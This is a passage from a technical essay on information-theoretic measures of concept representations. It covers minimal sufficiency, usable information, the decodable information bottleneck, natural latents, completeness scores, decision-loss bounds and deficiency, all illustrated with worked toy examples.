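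$$I(Y;X|g(C)) = I(Y;X|C) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad I(X;g(C)) = I(X;C).$$

If $C$ is minimal sufficient, then so is $g(C)$. This also follows from Lehmann and Scheffé's definition, because if $C$ is a function of another sufficient statistic, then so is $g(C)$. The bottleneck objective depends only on mutual information, so applying $g$ leaves it unchanged at every value of $\beta$.

In the cleaned CUB labels, all birds of a species share the same list of 112 attributes. If no two species share a list, the list and the species name determine each other, so the list is minimal sufficient for any photographs that determine the species, even though it has 112 entries and the species name has one. But the scrambled list, with entries such as "black wings or a cone-shaped beak, but not both", is also minimal sufficient. Requiring a representation to discard irrelevant detail therefore prevents it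 from keeping the snowy background but not from scrambling the attributes.

### Sufficiency and minimality for a limited reader

Dubois and colleagues repair the definitions by replacing mutual information with usable information. They describe the problem as a two-player game. Alice chooses a task and a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, such as linear classifiers, and Bob then trains an encoder for her. Alice receives a set of encoded examples with their labels and picks any classifier in her family that has the lowest possible loss on them. Several classifiers may tie, and Bob cannot control which one she picks, so he wants an encoder that will make her do well on new examples with any of them.

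A representation $Z$ is $\mathcal{V}$-sufficient if no other representation has more usable information about the target for the classifier family $\mathcal{V}$. This guarantees that $\mathcal{V}$ contains a good classifier. For example, when $\mathcal{V}$ is logistic regression, the code $(Y, N)$ is $\mathcal{V}$-sufficient but $(Y \text{ XOR } N, N)$ is not.

But passing does not guarantee that Alice will find the good classifier. Suppose her training data contain only the plain codes (0, 0) and (1, 1). A rule that uses the second digit instead of the first fits these examples perfectly but fails on (0, 1) and (1, 0). To prevent this, Bob should also make the irrelevant digit unreadable.

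That is the purpose of $\mathcal{V}$-minimality. Dubois and colleagues assign arbitrary labels to the examples of one class and measure how much usable information the representation provides about those labels. The average over all labellings and classes, $A_{\mathcal{V}}(Z)$, measures how well the family can tell members of the same class apart. A $\mathcal{V}$-sufficient representation is $\mathcal{V}$-minimal if this average is as low as possible. In the plain code, the class $Y = 1$ contains two codes, which differ in $N$. Of the four ways to label them with zeros and ones, two give both codes the same label, so there is nothing to predict, and the other two are $N$ and its opposite, which a logistic reader can predict perfectly. The average is therefore 0.5 bits, compared with zero if Bob sends $Y$ alone.

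The main theorem is that if $Z$ is $\mathcal{V}$-sufficient and $\mathcal{V}$-minimal, every classifier that Alice might pick has the lowest expected test loss that her family of classifiers can reach with any representation. This holds because the classifiers in her family cannot distinguish one crow from another, so she cannot fit the training crows in a way that fails for new ones.

The theorem assumes that the label is a deterministic function of the input. Without this assumption, sufficiency and minimality can conflict. In the example with four types of x-ray, some patients who need surgery have an x-ray that made surgery certain, and others have one that made it 90% likely. Sufficiency requires the reader to distinguish these x-rays because they call for different forecasts, but minimality penalises any distinction within a class. Arthritis grades are likely to violate the assumption,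 since two radiologists can grade the same image differently. The theorem also assumes finitely many possible inputs. A reviewer of the paper by Dubois and colleagues considered both assumptions limiting for ordinary machine learning.

To approximate such representations, Dubois and colleagues train an encoder to minimise

$$\beta\, A_{\mathcal{V}}(Z) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to Y).$$

They call this the decodable information bottleneck, or DIB. Here $\beta$ weights compression, so a high value favours less detail, the opposite of its effect in Tishby and colleagues' objective. In practice, the encoder feeds several small networks that share the architecture of Alice's family. One learns to predict the real label. The others, typically three or four, learn to predict arbitrary labels within each class, and the encoder learns to make them fail.

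The repair works as intended, because a scrambling that the reader cannot undo now lowers the score. But it doesn't favour recognisable concepts. If the label predictor is linear and the photographs determine the species, an ideal representation is a single number per species, and it need not include wings or beaks.

### Tests of the decodable bottleneck

Dubois and colleagues first tested whether Bob should train for Alice's own family of classifiers or for a more powerful one. They used CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and varied the width of each player's networks. Alice trained and tested her classifier on the same data, so the results showed what she could extract rather than how well she generalised. She did best when Bob had trained for networks as wide as hers, and worst when he had trained for much wider ones, because her classifier could not separate the classes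 in his representation. Ordinary sufficiency corresponds to an infinitely wide network, so it is a poor goal for Bob if Alice's network is narrow.

The tests of $\mathcal{V}$-minimality used a similar dataset with ten classes. Because the theorem concerns every classifier that fits the training data, Dubois and colleagues searched for the worst one by training classifiers to do well on the training set and badly on the test set. The second column below gives the test loss for this worst case, and the third gives it for the average case.

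| How Bob trained the encoder | Worst loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| No regularisation | 10.23 | 4.62 |
| Weight decay | 10.25 | 4.96 |
| Dropout | 1.90 | 1.49 |
| Bottleneck with mutual information (approximate) | 1.82 | 1.76 |
| DIB, for a larger family than Alice's | 1.94 | 1.74 |
| DIB, for a smaller family | 1.54 | 1.47 |
| DIB, for Alice's own family | 1.41 | 1.38 |

In theory, minimality for a larger family should protect Alice just as well as minimality for her own, because if a more powerful reader can't distinguish the examples, hers can't either. Dubois and colleagues attribute the worse result to the difficulty of estimating usable information for a larger family. In another test, they overlaid handwritten digits on the photographs as a distraction. As $\beta$ rose, the digits became harder for a classifier to read from the representation.

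These conditions favour the method. The experiment left out common training choices that also reduce overfitting, such as a high learning rate, and in standard classification DIB did slightly worse than dropout. A reviewer also noticed that the results did not match the theory. According to the theorem, the best representation is the most compressed one that is still $\mathcal{V}$-sufficient, which would put the best value of $\beta$ at around 0.01. The lowest worst-case loss instead occurred at $\beta = 10$, where the representation had lost a good deal of usable information about the label. Dubois and colleagues explain that a trade-off appears when Bob has only a finite sample. That is plausible, but it means that he cannot use the theorem to decide how much to compress.

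In the largest experiment, Dubois and colleagues trained convolutional image networks without DIB, varying depth, width, learning rate and other settings, and kept the 562 that fitted their training data almost perfectly. For each network, they treated the early layers as the encoder and the later layers as the reader, then measured how well a reader of that kind could predict arbitrary labels within a class. They compared this with the network's generalisation gap, the difference between its performance on training and test data.

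The rank correlation was 0.471 for the gap in accuracy and 0.498 for the gap in log loss. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.471 means that the measure ranks about 74% of network pairs correctly by their accuracy gap. Of the four existing measures that Dubois and colleagues tested on the same networks, the best reached 0.385 for accuracy and 0.357 for log loss. The advantage for accuracy is less certain, because an earlier study found a correlation of 0.484 for one of those measures, using a slightly different implementation and other networks. Measuring with a larger family than the network's own later layers gave slightly higher correlations (0.482 and 0.505), which the theory does not predict. The study did not establish that minimality causes networks to generalise, because a setting such as dropout could affect both minimality and generalisation.

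### Natural latents

Sufficiency is relative to a chosen target. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) take another part of the world as the target to study when one agent can translate its concepts into another's. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observations $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the observations with a latent variable, a variable in its model that it does not observe directly. The two latent variables may be completely different.

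Two conditions matter:

- A variable $M$ satisfies mediation if $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent once $M$ is known, so that $I(X_1;X_2|M) = 0$. Everything the observations have in common then goes through $M$.
- A variable $R$ satisfies redundancy if each observation alone determines it, so that $H(R|X_1) = H(R|X_2) = 0$.

A natural latent satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium, where the observations are the detailed states of two distant regions. One can measure the temperature very precisely from either region, and given the temperature, the positions and speeds of the molecules in one region provide almost no information about those in the other.

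A natural latent is also a minimal sufficient statistic. Since one can calculate the temperature from the first region and nothing else about that region helps to predict the second, it is sufficient. It is minimal because of the paper's central theorem, which states that any mediator determines any redundant variable. Both observations determine $R$, so $R$ is something they share, and $M$ accounts for everything they share. In symbols,

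$$H(R|M) \le I(X_1;X_2|M) = 0.$$

Real variables rarely meet these conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also measure the errors in bits. If $I(X_1;X_2|M)$ is at most $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ and each observation leaves at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ bits of uncertainty about $R$, then

$$H(R|M) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\epsilon_{\text{red}}.$$

In their worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with every bias equally likely beforehand. The bias is an exact mediator because the tosses are independent once it is known. The redundant variable is whether most of the first 1,000 tosses were heads. The first batch determines this exactly, and the second leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it, nearly all from coins close to fair. The theorem guarantees that knowing the bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty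 about the majority. A more careful calculation lowers this bound to 0.058 bits.

Now suppose that Alice's variable is a natural latent and Bob's is any mediator. By the theorem, Bob's variable determines Alice's. If his is also a natural latent, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that if every mediator Bob could choose determines Alice's variable, then hers is a natural latent. Bob could choose $X_1$ itself, since it trivially accounts for everything it shares with $X_2$, or he could choose $X_2$. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of each one alone.

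The theorem gives a reason to expect that a network's internal variables contain a familiar concept. "Black wings" is redundant between the left and right wings of most birds, because either wing shows the colour. If an internal variable accounts for everything the two wings have in common, it must determine whether they are black. This holds even if the concept is not itself a mediator.

However, the premises require the network and the person to agree on the probabilities of what both wings look like, and a network that has learned only to name species may not represent those probabilities. Natural latents also do not always exist. An exact one requires the two observations to share an exactly computable feature and to be otherwise independent.

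An older, less strict definition of redundancy lets a latent variable remain uncertain after both observations, as long as the second adds nothing about it once the first is known. A comment on *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* gives the example of a foggy mirror and goosebumps, which may both reveal whether a room is cold without revealing its exact temperature. The post claimed to prove that whenever such a variable exists, even approximately, there is also one that each observation approximately determines. In the example, that second variable would be whether the room is cold. One step of the proof was invalid, and the post now links to a new proof from 2026. The translation theorem does not depend on this result because it uses the stricter definition.

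Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. "Determines" means that no uncertainty remains for a reader with unlimited computation. Suppose Bob's variable is the temperature of the gas, padded with random digits and encrypted with RSA. It still determines the temperature exactly and is still a mediator, but Alice could not read it without the private key. Wentworth and Lorell claim translatability only "in principle", and note that agents who want to communicate must still work out which words refer to which variables. Finding out whether a particular reader can make the translation requires measuring how much usable information Bob's variable contains about Alice's.

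## Calculating what a concept set leaves out

When a reader predicts a target from concepts instead of the original input, the whole loss consists of missing information, which the concepts omit, and unusable information, which the concepts contain but the reader cannot extract.

Suppose an encoder computes the concepts $C$ from the input $X$. Then, as in the proof of the data processing inequality,

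$$I(X;Y) = I(C;Y) + I(Y;X|C).$$

Subtracting the reader's usable information from both sides gives

$$I(X;Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(C \to Y) = \underbrace{I(Y;X|C)}_{\text{missing}} + \underbrace{I(C;Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(C \to Y)}_{\text{unusable}}.$$

The left side is all the information about the target that an unlimited reader could get from the input, minus what the actual reader gets from the concepts. Neither term on the right can be negative if the actual reader can state the target's base rates.

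The base-rate entropy cancels, so the same equation holds for log losses:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|C) - H(Y|X) = \left[H(Y|C) - H(Y|X)\right] + \left[H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|C) - H(Y|C)\right].$$

Three fitted models are therefore enough for an estimate. Suppose a large network predicts labels from photographs of birds with a held-out loss of 0.6 bits, another large network predicts them from the concepts with a loss of 1.5 bits, and the linear label predictor has a loss of 2.1 bits on the same concepts. The estimates are 0.9 bits of missing information (1.5 − 0.6) and 0.6 bits that the concepts contain but the linear predictor can't use (2.1 − 1.5). If the photograph network is worse than the best possible predictor, the estimate of missing information is too low. If the large concept network is worse than it could be, some unusable information is counted as missing.

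Espinosa Zarlenga argues that concept sets are usually incomplete in practice, because labels are expensive and nobody can list every concept that a future task will need. Models that use automatically generated concept sets also tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and he infers that these sets lack information found in the images. But the gap could instead come from a weak label predictor, which would be the case if a large network trained on the same concepts closed it.

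### A worked example

Let $A$, $B$ and $D$ be independent fair bits, and let the input contain all three. The target $Y$ equals $A$ if $D = 0$ and $B$ if $D = 1$. The concept set contains $A$ and $B$ but not the switch $D$.

The input determines the target, so it carries 1 bit of information about the target. Half the time, $A$ and $B$ agree, and the concepts also determine the target. The other half, $A$ and $B$ disagree, and the target is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The concepts therefore carry 0.5 bits about the target and leave out the other 0.5 bits.

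A linear layer followed by a sigmoid can use all the information in the concepts. With the logit $t(A + B - 1)$, it forecasts 50% when the bits disagree and, as $t$ grows, approaches certainty when they agree.

Recoding the concepts as $(A \text{ XOR } B, B)$ loses no further information, because the recoding is invertible. But the logistic reader's best forecast is now that $Y$ equals $B$ with a probability of 75%. Its loss is 0.81 bits, which leaves 0.19 bits of usable information. An ideal reader would forecast that $Y$ equals $B$ with certainty when the first digit is 0, and would forecast 50% when the first digit is 1. The logistic reader can't do this, because a weight on the first digit shifts the forecast in the same direction whether $B$ is 0 or 1, so it can't move both forecasts towards 50%.

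| What the logistic reader receives | Missing | Unusable | Usable |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(A, B)$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $(A \text{ XOR } B, B)$ | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| The full input $(A, B, D)$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $(A \text{ AND NOT } D,\; B \text{ AND } D)$ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row adds up to the 1 bit in the input. The logistic reader gets only 0.5 bits from the full input, because a weighted sum cannot use $D$ to choose between $A$ and $B$. Exchanging $A$ with $B$ and reversing $D$ leaves the target unchanged, so a positive weight on $D$ gives the same log loss as the corresponding negative one. Since the log loss is convex, a weight of zero gives a loss that is no higher.

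### The same limited reader on both sides

It may seem fairer to give the same reader the input and then the concepts, and to call the difference the loss. That difference is

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(C \to Y) = \text{missing} + \text{unusable in } C - \text{unusable in } X.$$

For the concepts $(A, B)$, the measure is $0.5 + 0 - 0.5 = 0$. The concepts omit the switch and half of the information about the target, but the logistic reader loses nothing by this measure because it did not use the switch even when the switch was available.

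The difference can also be negative. The last row of the table has two concepts, "$A$ is 1 and the switch selects it" and "$B$ is 1 and the switch selects it". The target is 1 exactly when one of them is true, so the logistic reader extracts the whole bit, and the loss relative to the full input is −0.5 bits. Xu and colleagues give this kind of improvement as the reason for learning features. Similarly, a linear classifier would do much better with a good list of bird attributes than with the pixels of a photograph, even if the list omitted a lot.

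Accuracy can also fall even when the loss in bits is zero. A linear cut-off on the full input can predict the target correctly for seven of the eight inputs, but no rule using only $A$ and $B$ is right more than 75% of the time. The cut-off adds no usable information for the logistic reader because its one error would be made with high confidence.

A comparison with a single reader shows whether that reader would be better off with the concepts than with the raw input. Finding out what the concepts omit requires using the strongest available model on the raw input.

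Katende's *Interpretive Efficiency* (2025) proposes a normalised score for the share of task-relevant information that passes through a representation people can interpret. One of its axioms requires that further processing never raise the score. Mutual information satisfies this axiom, but usable information does not, as the last row of the table shows. Katende also warns that an estimated share can exceed 1 when the numerator and denominator estimates have different biases.

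### Concepts that annotators supply

The decomposition changes if the concepts can contain information about the target that the input lacks. Splitting the information that $X$ and $C$ hold jointly in both orders gives

$$I(X;Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(C \to Y) = \text{missing} + \text{unusable} - I(C;Y|X).$$

The final term is the information the annotator adds beyond what is in the photograph. It is zero if annotators look only at the photograph, even if they make random mistakes. It is positive if a radiologist has also seen the patient's records, or if someone copied a bird's attributes from its species.

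In the toy world of crow, raven, cardinal and blue jay, suppose each photograph shows the wings but hides the tail. The only concept is "wedge-shaped tail", which is true only of the raven and which the annotator copies from a field guide. The concept leaves out 0.69 bits of the photograph's information about the species, because when the tail is not wedge-shaped, the photograph still separates the black-winged crow from the cardinal and the blue jay. Subtracting the concept's 0.81 bits from the photograph's 1 bit gives a loss of only 0.19 bits, because the annotation also adds 0.5 bits about the species that the photograph lacks.

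When annotators supply the concepts, it is better to estimate $I(Y;X|C)$ directly by comparing a model that receives the concepts with one that receives both the concepts and the photograph. This estimate measures what the labels leave out, not how well an encoder could recover those labels from the photograph. For example, the cleaned CUB labels may fully determine the species, but an encoder can't reliably predict the shape of a bird's beak from a photograph taken from behind.

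### Completeness scores

Researchers who study concepts often report accuracy instead of bits. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2020) defines a completeness score for a trained network. The paper divides the network into an early part, which turns an input into features, and a head $h$, which turns the features into a prediction. Each concept is a direction in feature space. A concept's score for one part of the input, such as a patch of an image, measures how closely that part's features align with the direction.

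A decoder $g$ then tries to rebuild the features from the concept scores, and the original head makes a prediction from the result. The completeness score is

$$\eta = \frac{\text{best accuracy of } h(g(\text{concept scores})) - \text{chance}}{\text{accuracy of the original network} - \text{chance}}.$$

The completeness score is 0 if the concepts are no better than chance and 1 if they preserve the network's full accuracy. In the worked example, a network that has learned the rule is always right, chance accuracy is 0.5, and the best accuracy from $A$ and $B$ is 0.75, so the score is $(0.75 - 0.5)/(1 - 0.5) = 0.5$.

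The score equals the share of bits the concepts keep, but this is a coincidence. A linear decoder that always answers $B$ from the recoded concepts $(A \text{ XOR } B, B)$ is also right 75% of the time, so its score stays at 0.5. The logistic reader's usable information, however, falls from 0.5 to 0.19 bits, because its predicted probabilities no longer separate the cases where the answer is certain from those where it is a guess.

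Accuracy can also miss a concept's contribution entirely. For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no prediction, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, derive the best accuracy without training any decoder. If $h(x)$ is the network's prediction, coded as $-1$ or $+1$, it is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{c} p(c)\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[h(x)|c]\,\big|.$$

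With $A$ alone, the average prediction is $+0.5$ when $A$ is 1 and $-0.5$ when $A$ is 0, which gives an accuracy of 0.75. Adding $B$ raises the mutual information from 0.19 to 0.5 bits but leaves the accuracy, and therefore the completeness score, unchanged.

Yeh and colleagues divide a set's score among its concepts using the Shapley value from game theory. It averages how much adding each concept raises completeness across all orders of adding the concepts. With only $A$ and $B$, each gets 0.25. If the switch $D$ is also a concept, $A$ and $B$ get 5/12 each and $D$ gets 1/6, although $D$ alone gives no information about the target.

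### Experiments with completeness

Yeh and colleagues used the completeness score to find concepts as well as to evaluate them. Their method adjusts the directions to maximise a substitute for completeness, while also favouring directions that align closely with their nearest patches and differ from one another.

The first test used artificial images in which only five of fifteen possible shapes affected the labels. Twenty people looked at the ten image patches closest to each discovered concept and chose the shape that the patches had in common. Participants identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, and an average of between 2.75 and 3.9 with each of the four alternatives, which included clustering and principal component analysis.

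The method started with 70 concepts for a network that classified photographs of 50 kinds of animal with 90% accuracy. Removing near-duplicates left 53 concepts, which had higher completeness than the alternatives. One responded to grass and was important for recognising squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

The last experiment used a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy. Four concepts had a completeness of 0.97, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 89%. Yeh and colleagues also added phrases typical of each concept to the end of reviews. The network's average score, where higher means more positive, was 0.516 before the phrases were added. It fell to 0.103 with phrases from the most directly negative concept and rose to 0.678 with phrases from the most enthusiastic one, so the concepts were connected to the network's behaviour.

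However, the decoder received more information than "four concepts" suggests, because it got four real numbers for every ten-word stretch of the review. A person who knew only that a review contained harsh criticism and some praise would have far less information. Concept scores can also carry information that the concepts' true values lack, which inflates completeness. Yeh and colleagues recognise that a set can be complete without making sense to people, and suggest that the network may then be relying on concepts that are hard to explain.

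### The decoder behind a completeness score

A completeness score depends on the decoder, just as usable information depends on the reader. Yeh and colleagues allow the decoder to be linear or a neural network, and they used a network with 500 hidden units in their experiments.

In the earlier example, two bird species differ in whether exactly one of two concepts is present. A decoder that always gives the same answer has a completeness of 0. A linear cut-off can classify three of the four combinations correctly, which gives a completeness of 0.5. A decoder that can multiply the two concepts has a completeness of 1. The usable information for a logistic reader is zero here, so a completeness of 0.5 may come from a decoder that is confidently wrong a quarter of the time.

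Keeping the original head also affects the score. Yeh and colleagues keep it so that the score reflects the network they want to explain, and because training only $g$ is faster. But the head may already combine the concepts in the way the task requires. If it computes the exclusive-or of its inputs, even a linear $g$ can pass the two bird concepts through unchanged and score 1. The score then shows that the concepts suffice for someone who already has the network's decoding rule. A birdwatcher doesn't have that rule, and for a concept bottleneck model the relevant decoder is the label predictor.

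### The true label or the model's output

Although Yeh and colleagues want to explain a network, their formula compares predictions with the true label. Two consequences follow.

- The score can exceed 1. If a network is right 90% of the time on a two-class task and a decoder can recover every true label from the concepts, the score is $0.5/0.4 = 1.25$.
- A score of 1 does not mean that the concepts reproduce the network's predictions. The network and the decoder could each be right 90% of the time but make their mistakes on different inputs, in which case they would agree on only 80%.

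Feng and colleagues therefore replace the label with the network's own output. In their example, a model decides on loans, and whether an applicant eventually repaid is irrelevant to how the applicant's profession affected the model's decision.

A concept can be sufficient for predicting the true label but not the network's output. Suppose a network distinguishes ravens from crows by the snow in the background. Given the black wings, "wedge-shaped tail" is sufficient for predicting the true species, but it cannot predict the network's output when a crow stands in snow. "Snowy background" is therefore the better concept for auditing the network, even though the tail is better for identifying the bird.

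### Many tasks and the model's representation

When people will use a concept set for several tasks, one option is to calculate the missing information for the most detailed target from which the others follow. A concept set never misses more information about a coarser target than about the original one, so concepts that lose nothing about the species also lose nothing about the genus. Almudévar and Ortega tested a version of this for the similarity between networks, using photographs in 100 classes that fall into 20 broader groups. They kept the trained networks fixed and fitted new heads for the 20 groups. The researchers found that pairs of networks were almost always at least as interchangeable for the broad groups as for the original classes, and they attribute the few exceptions to noise in training.

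The most detailed target is the input itself. In the worked example, the concepts omit exactly 1 bit of the input, the switch, so they can't omit more than 1 bit about any target. For photographs, this upper bound is too high to be of much use, because no list of bird attributes can reproduce every pixel.

A less extreme choice is the network's internal representation. Almudévar and Ortega measure how well a map $\psi$ from an allowed family can reconstruct one representation from another:

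$$S_{\mathcal{V}}(Z_1 \to Z_2) = 1 - \frac{\min_{\psi}\,\mathbb{E}\,\|Z_2 - \psi(Z_1)\|^2}{\text{Var}(Z_2)}.$$

This is the share of variance explained, $R^2$, so it is a normalised form of usable information for a predictor that outputs Gaussian distributions with fixed variance. They calculate it in both directions and report the lower value. Their experiments compare networks with one another, but $Z_1$ could also be a list of concepts and $Z_2$ a network's features. Predicting the features from the concepts would then measure what the concepts omit, and predicting the concepts from the features would measure whether the features contain the concepts.

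If a network's features are $A$, $B$ and $D$, a linear map from the concepts $(A, B)$ recovers two of the three and scores 2/3. From the recoded concepts $(A \text{ XOR } B, B)$, it recovers only $B$ and scores 1/3. A map that can also multiply the two recoded concepts recovers $A$ as well and scores 2/3. Almudévar and Ortega prove that allowing a richer family of maps never lowers the score. They compared 12,459 pairs of layers from 58 trained image networks, and for every pair the score rose as they allowed rotations first, then a change of scale, then any linear map with a constant.

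Standard measures of similarity between representations also implicitly assume a particular reader. CKA and RSA compare the distances or similarities among examples without fitting any map. In fully connected networks, they closely tracked the score for rotations with a change of scale ($R^2$ of 0.937 and 0.912), while SVCCA tracked it less closely (0.650). A researcher who reports CKA between concepts and features is in effect measuring what a reader could recover by rotating and rescaling the concepts.

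A network's features contain much information that is irrelevant to the task, so a low score does not show that the concepts are inadequate. Almudévar and Ortega often found that two layers could serve the same task almost equally well even though neither could reconstruct the other. A high score can also mislead, because it weights features by their variance, not their relevance. If the network stored the switch $D$ as 0 or 0.1 while $A$ and $B$ were 0 or 1, the concepts $(A, B)$ would score 0.995 but lack half a bit of information about the target.

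### From bits to decisions

Someone who relies on the concepts usually wants to make a good decision, such as whether to operate on a knee. Let the utility $u(y, a)$ of taking action $a$ when the target is $y$ lie between 0 and 1. The expected loss is the best average utility available from the input minus the best available from the concepts. It satisfies

$$\text{expected loss} \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,I(Y;X|C)},$$

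where the information is in nats.

The proof uses a hypothetical reader who has only the concepts but imitates one who has the input. Let $a^*(x)$ be the best action for input $x$.

1. The imitator sees the concept values $c$, draws a random input $x'$ from those that share these values, and takes the action $a^*(x')$.
2. For someone who has the real input, the target and the input follow the joint distribution $p(y, x|c)$. For the imitator, the target and the drawn input are independent, so they follow $p(y|c)\,p(x|c)$.
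3. A utility between 0 and 1 can differ on average between two distributions by at most their total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event.
4. Pinsker's inequality states that this distance is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence in nats. Here the divergence is the information that the input adds about the target at the value $c$.
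5. The square root is concave, so averaging over $c$ gives at most $\sqrt{I(Y;X|C)/2}$. The best decision from the concepts is at least as good as the imitator's, so its loss is no larger.

The bound also holds for annotators' labels, because the proof does not require an encoder to have computed the concepts. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, proved a bound of this kind for a broad class of loss functions and developed a statistical test of whether a transformation is lossless for every loss function. Omanwar, Alajaji and Linder (2025), in *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures*, extended the bound to noisy versions of the input. In their numerical examples, replacing mutual information with other divergences sometimes gave a tighter bound.

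In the worked example, the concept set leaves out half a bit (0.347 nats), so the bound is $\sqrt{0.173} = 0.42$. If a correct prediction scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the actual loss is the drop in accuracy from 1 to 0.75, or 0.25. The imitator guesses the switch at random and also loses exactly 0.25, so the first three steps do not loosen the bound. Pinsker's inequality raises the figure to 0.29, and averaging before taking the square root raises it to 0.42.

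The bound is useful only within a narrow range. When more than 2 nats (about 2.9 bits) of information are missing, it exceeds 1 and places no limit on the fall in accuracy. Because of the square root, it also allows a noticeable fall when little information is missing. Zhang and colleagues treat estimates of usable information below 0.01 bits as zero, but with 0.01 bits missing, accuracy could still fall by up to 6 percentage points. Guaranteeing a fall of no more than one point would require less than 0.0003 bits to be missing.

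It also assumes a reader who makes the best use of the concepts. A limited reader who acts on its own forecast can overrate the action it chooses and underrate the best one, each by up to the total variation distance between the forecast and the truth. When an encoder computes the concepts, the same reasoning limits this reader's loss to $\sqrt{2(\text{missing} + \text{unusable})}$, with both terms again in nats. For the recoded concepts this limit exceeds 1, although the logistic reader's actual loss in accuracy is still 0.25.

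### Equal bits with unequal value

A bound has to allow for the worst case because the same number of bits can be more or less useful. Suppose $Y$ is whether a patient needs surgery. One concept set, $(A, B)$, determines $Y$ for half of patients and gives no information about $Y$ for the rest. Another is a single concept that matches $Y$ for 89% of patients and is wrong for the rest. Both carry 0.5 bits about $Y$, so both leave out 0.5 bits.

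Which concept set is better depends on the actions available. If the surgeon must decide immediately, the single concept is better, with an accuracy of 0.89 compared with 0.75 for $(A, B)$. If the surgeon can also ask for a second opinion, which has a utility of 0.9, $(A, B)$ is better. With $(A, B)$, the surgeon decides correctly half the time and asks the other half, for an average utility of 0.95. With the single concept, deciding immediately has an average utility of 0.89, so the surgeon always asks and gets 0.9.

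*The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) presents David Blackwell's theorem that one source of information is at least as good as another for every decision exactly when passing the first source's output through a further channel can simulate the second. This channel may add noise but has no access to the target. For example, if an assistant randomly changes 10% of the values in a list of concepts, the original list is at least as good as the changed one for any decision.

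Neither of the surgeon's concept sets can simulate the other. Banerjee, Olbrich and colleagues note in *Unique Informations and Deficiencies* (2018) that most pairs of variables cannot be ranked in this way. We can rank more pairs if we consider fewer decisions. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) describes the Lehmann order, which covers only problems in which higher actions are more valuable in higher states. Choosing stronger treatment for more severe arthritis could be such a problem.

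Lucien Le Cam's deficiency replaces Blackwell's yes-or-no comparison with a number. It is the error that remains in the best possible simulation of one source from another. If $P_y$ and $Q_y$ are the distributions of the two sources' outputs when the target is $y$, and $K$ is a channel that the simulator may choose, the deficiency of $P$ relative to $Q$ is

$$\delta(P, Q) = \min_K \max_y \text{TV}(K \circ P_y,\, Q_y),$$

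where TV is total variation distance. *Complementary Information Sources* (2026) suggests using it to judge how much someone could lose by changing data providers or by replacing a set of diagnostic tests. An equivalent definition in *Information in additional observations of a non-parametric experiment that is not estimable* (2020) refers directly to decisions: the deficiency is the smallest extra risk that covers every suitably scaled decision problem.

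In the worked example, the deficiency of $(A, B)$ relative to the full input is 0.25, so no decision with utilities between 0 and 1 can lose more than 0.25. The bound from missing information was 0.42. The single noisy concept has a deficiency of 0.11 relative to the full input. The deficiency between the two concept sets depends on which one replaces the other. Replacing the noisy concept with $(A, B)$ loses at most 0.14, which is the difference in accuracy when the surgeon must decide immediately. Replacing $(A, B)$ with the noisy concept loses at most 0.055, slightly more than the 0.05 that the surgeon loses when a second opinion is available.

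Banerjee and colleagues define a version of deficiency in bits, which averages over the target and uses Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is never greater than the missing information, and the same square-root formula turns it into a bound on the loss. For $(A, B)$ it is 0.415 bits, which improves the bound from 0.42 to 0.38. The gap between deficiency and missing information can be larger when the labels come from annotators. If the photograph and the label are two independent, equally noisy copies of the target, each adds information to the other, so some information is missing from the label. But the deficiency is zero, because someone who used the label instead of the photograph would lose nothing in any decision.

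Deficiency is harder to estimate than a difference between log losses, because it requires the distribution of the inputs for each value of the target and a search over all possible simulations. It also places no limit on the reader's computation. $(A, B)$ and $(A \text{ XOR } B, B)$ can each simulate the other perfectly, so their mutual deficiencies are zero. But when a second opinion is available, a surgeon who relies on the logistic reader's forecasts does worse with the recoded concepts. The surgeon gets 0.95 with $(A, B)$ but 0.9 with the recoded concepts, because every forecast then has 75% confidence and the surgeon always asks for a second opinion.

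## Measuring extra information hidden in concept scores

A model's concept scores can contain information that the concepts themselves leave out. In the toy world of crow, raven, cardinal and blue jay, the label "black wings" provides 1 of the 2 bits needed to name the species. Suppose an encoder gives this concept a probability of 0.93 for every crow, 0.83 for every raven, 0.12 for every blue jay and 0.05 for every cardinal. All four scores are on the correct side of one half, so the concept accuracy is perfect. But each species has a different score, so a linear layer with a softmax output can extract both bits, the second of which is leakage. Anyone who tested sufficiency on the scores would wrongly conclude that wing colour alone distinguishes the four species.

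An encoder can produce such scores even if it never learns about the species during training. A probability reflects how far an image lies from the encoder's boundary between "yes" and "no", and the target may vary with that distance.

Because the encoder computes its scores from the input alone, they cannot add more about the target than the labels leave out:

$$I(Y;\hat{C}|C) \le I(Y;X|C).$$

If the true concepts are sufficient for the target, this kind of leakage is impossible, but a concept's score can still leak information about other concepts.

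### Early demonstrations

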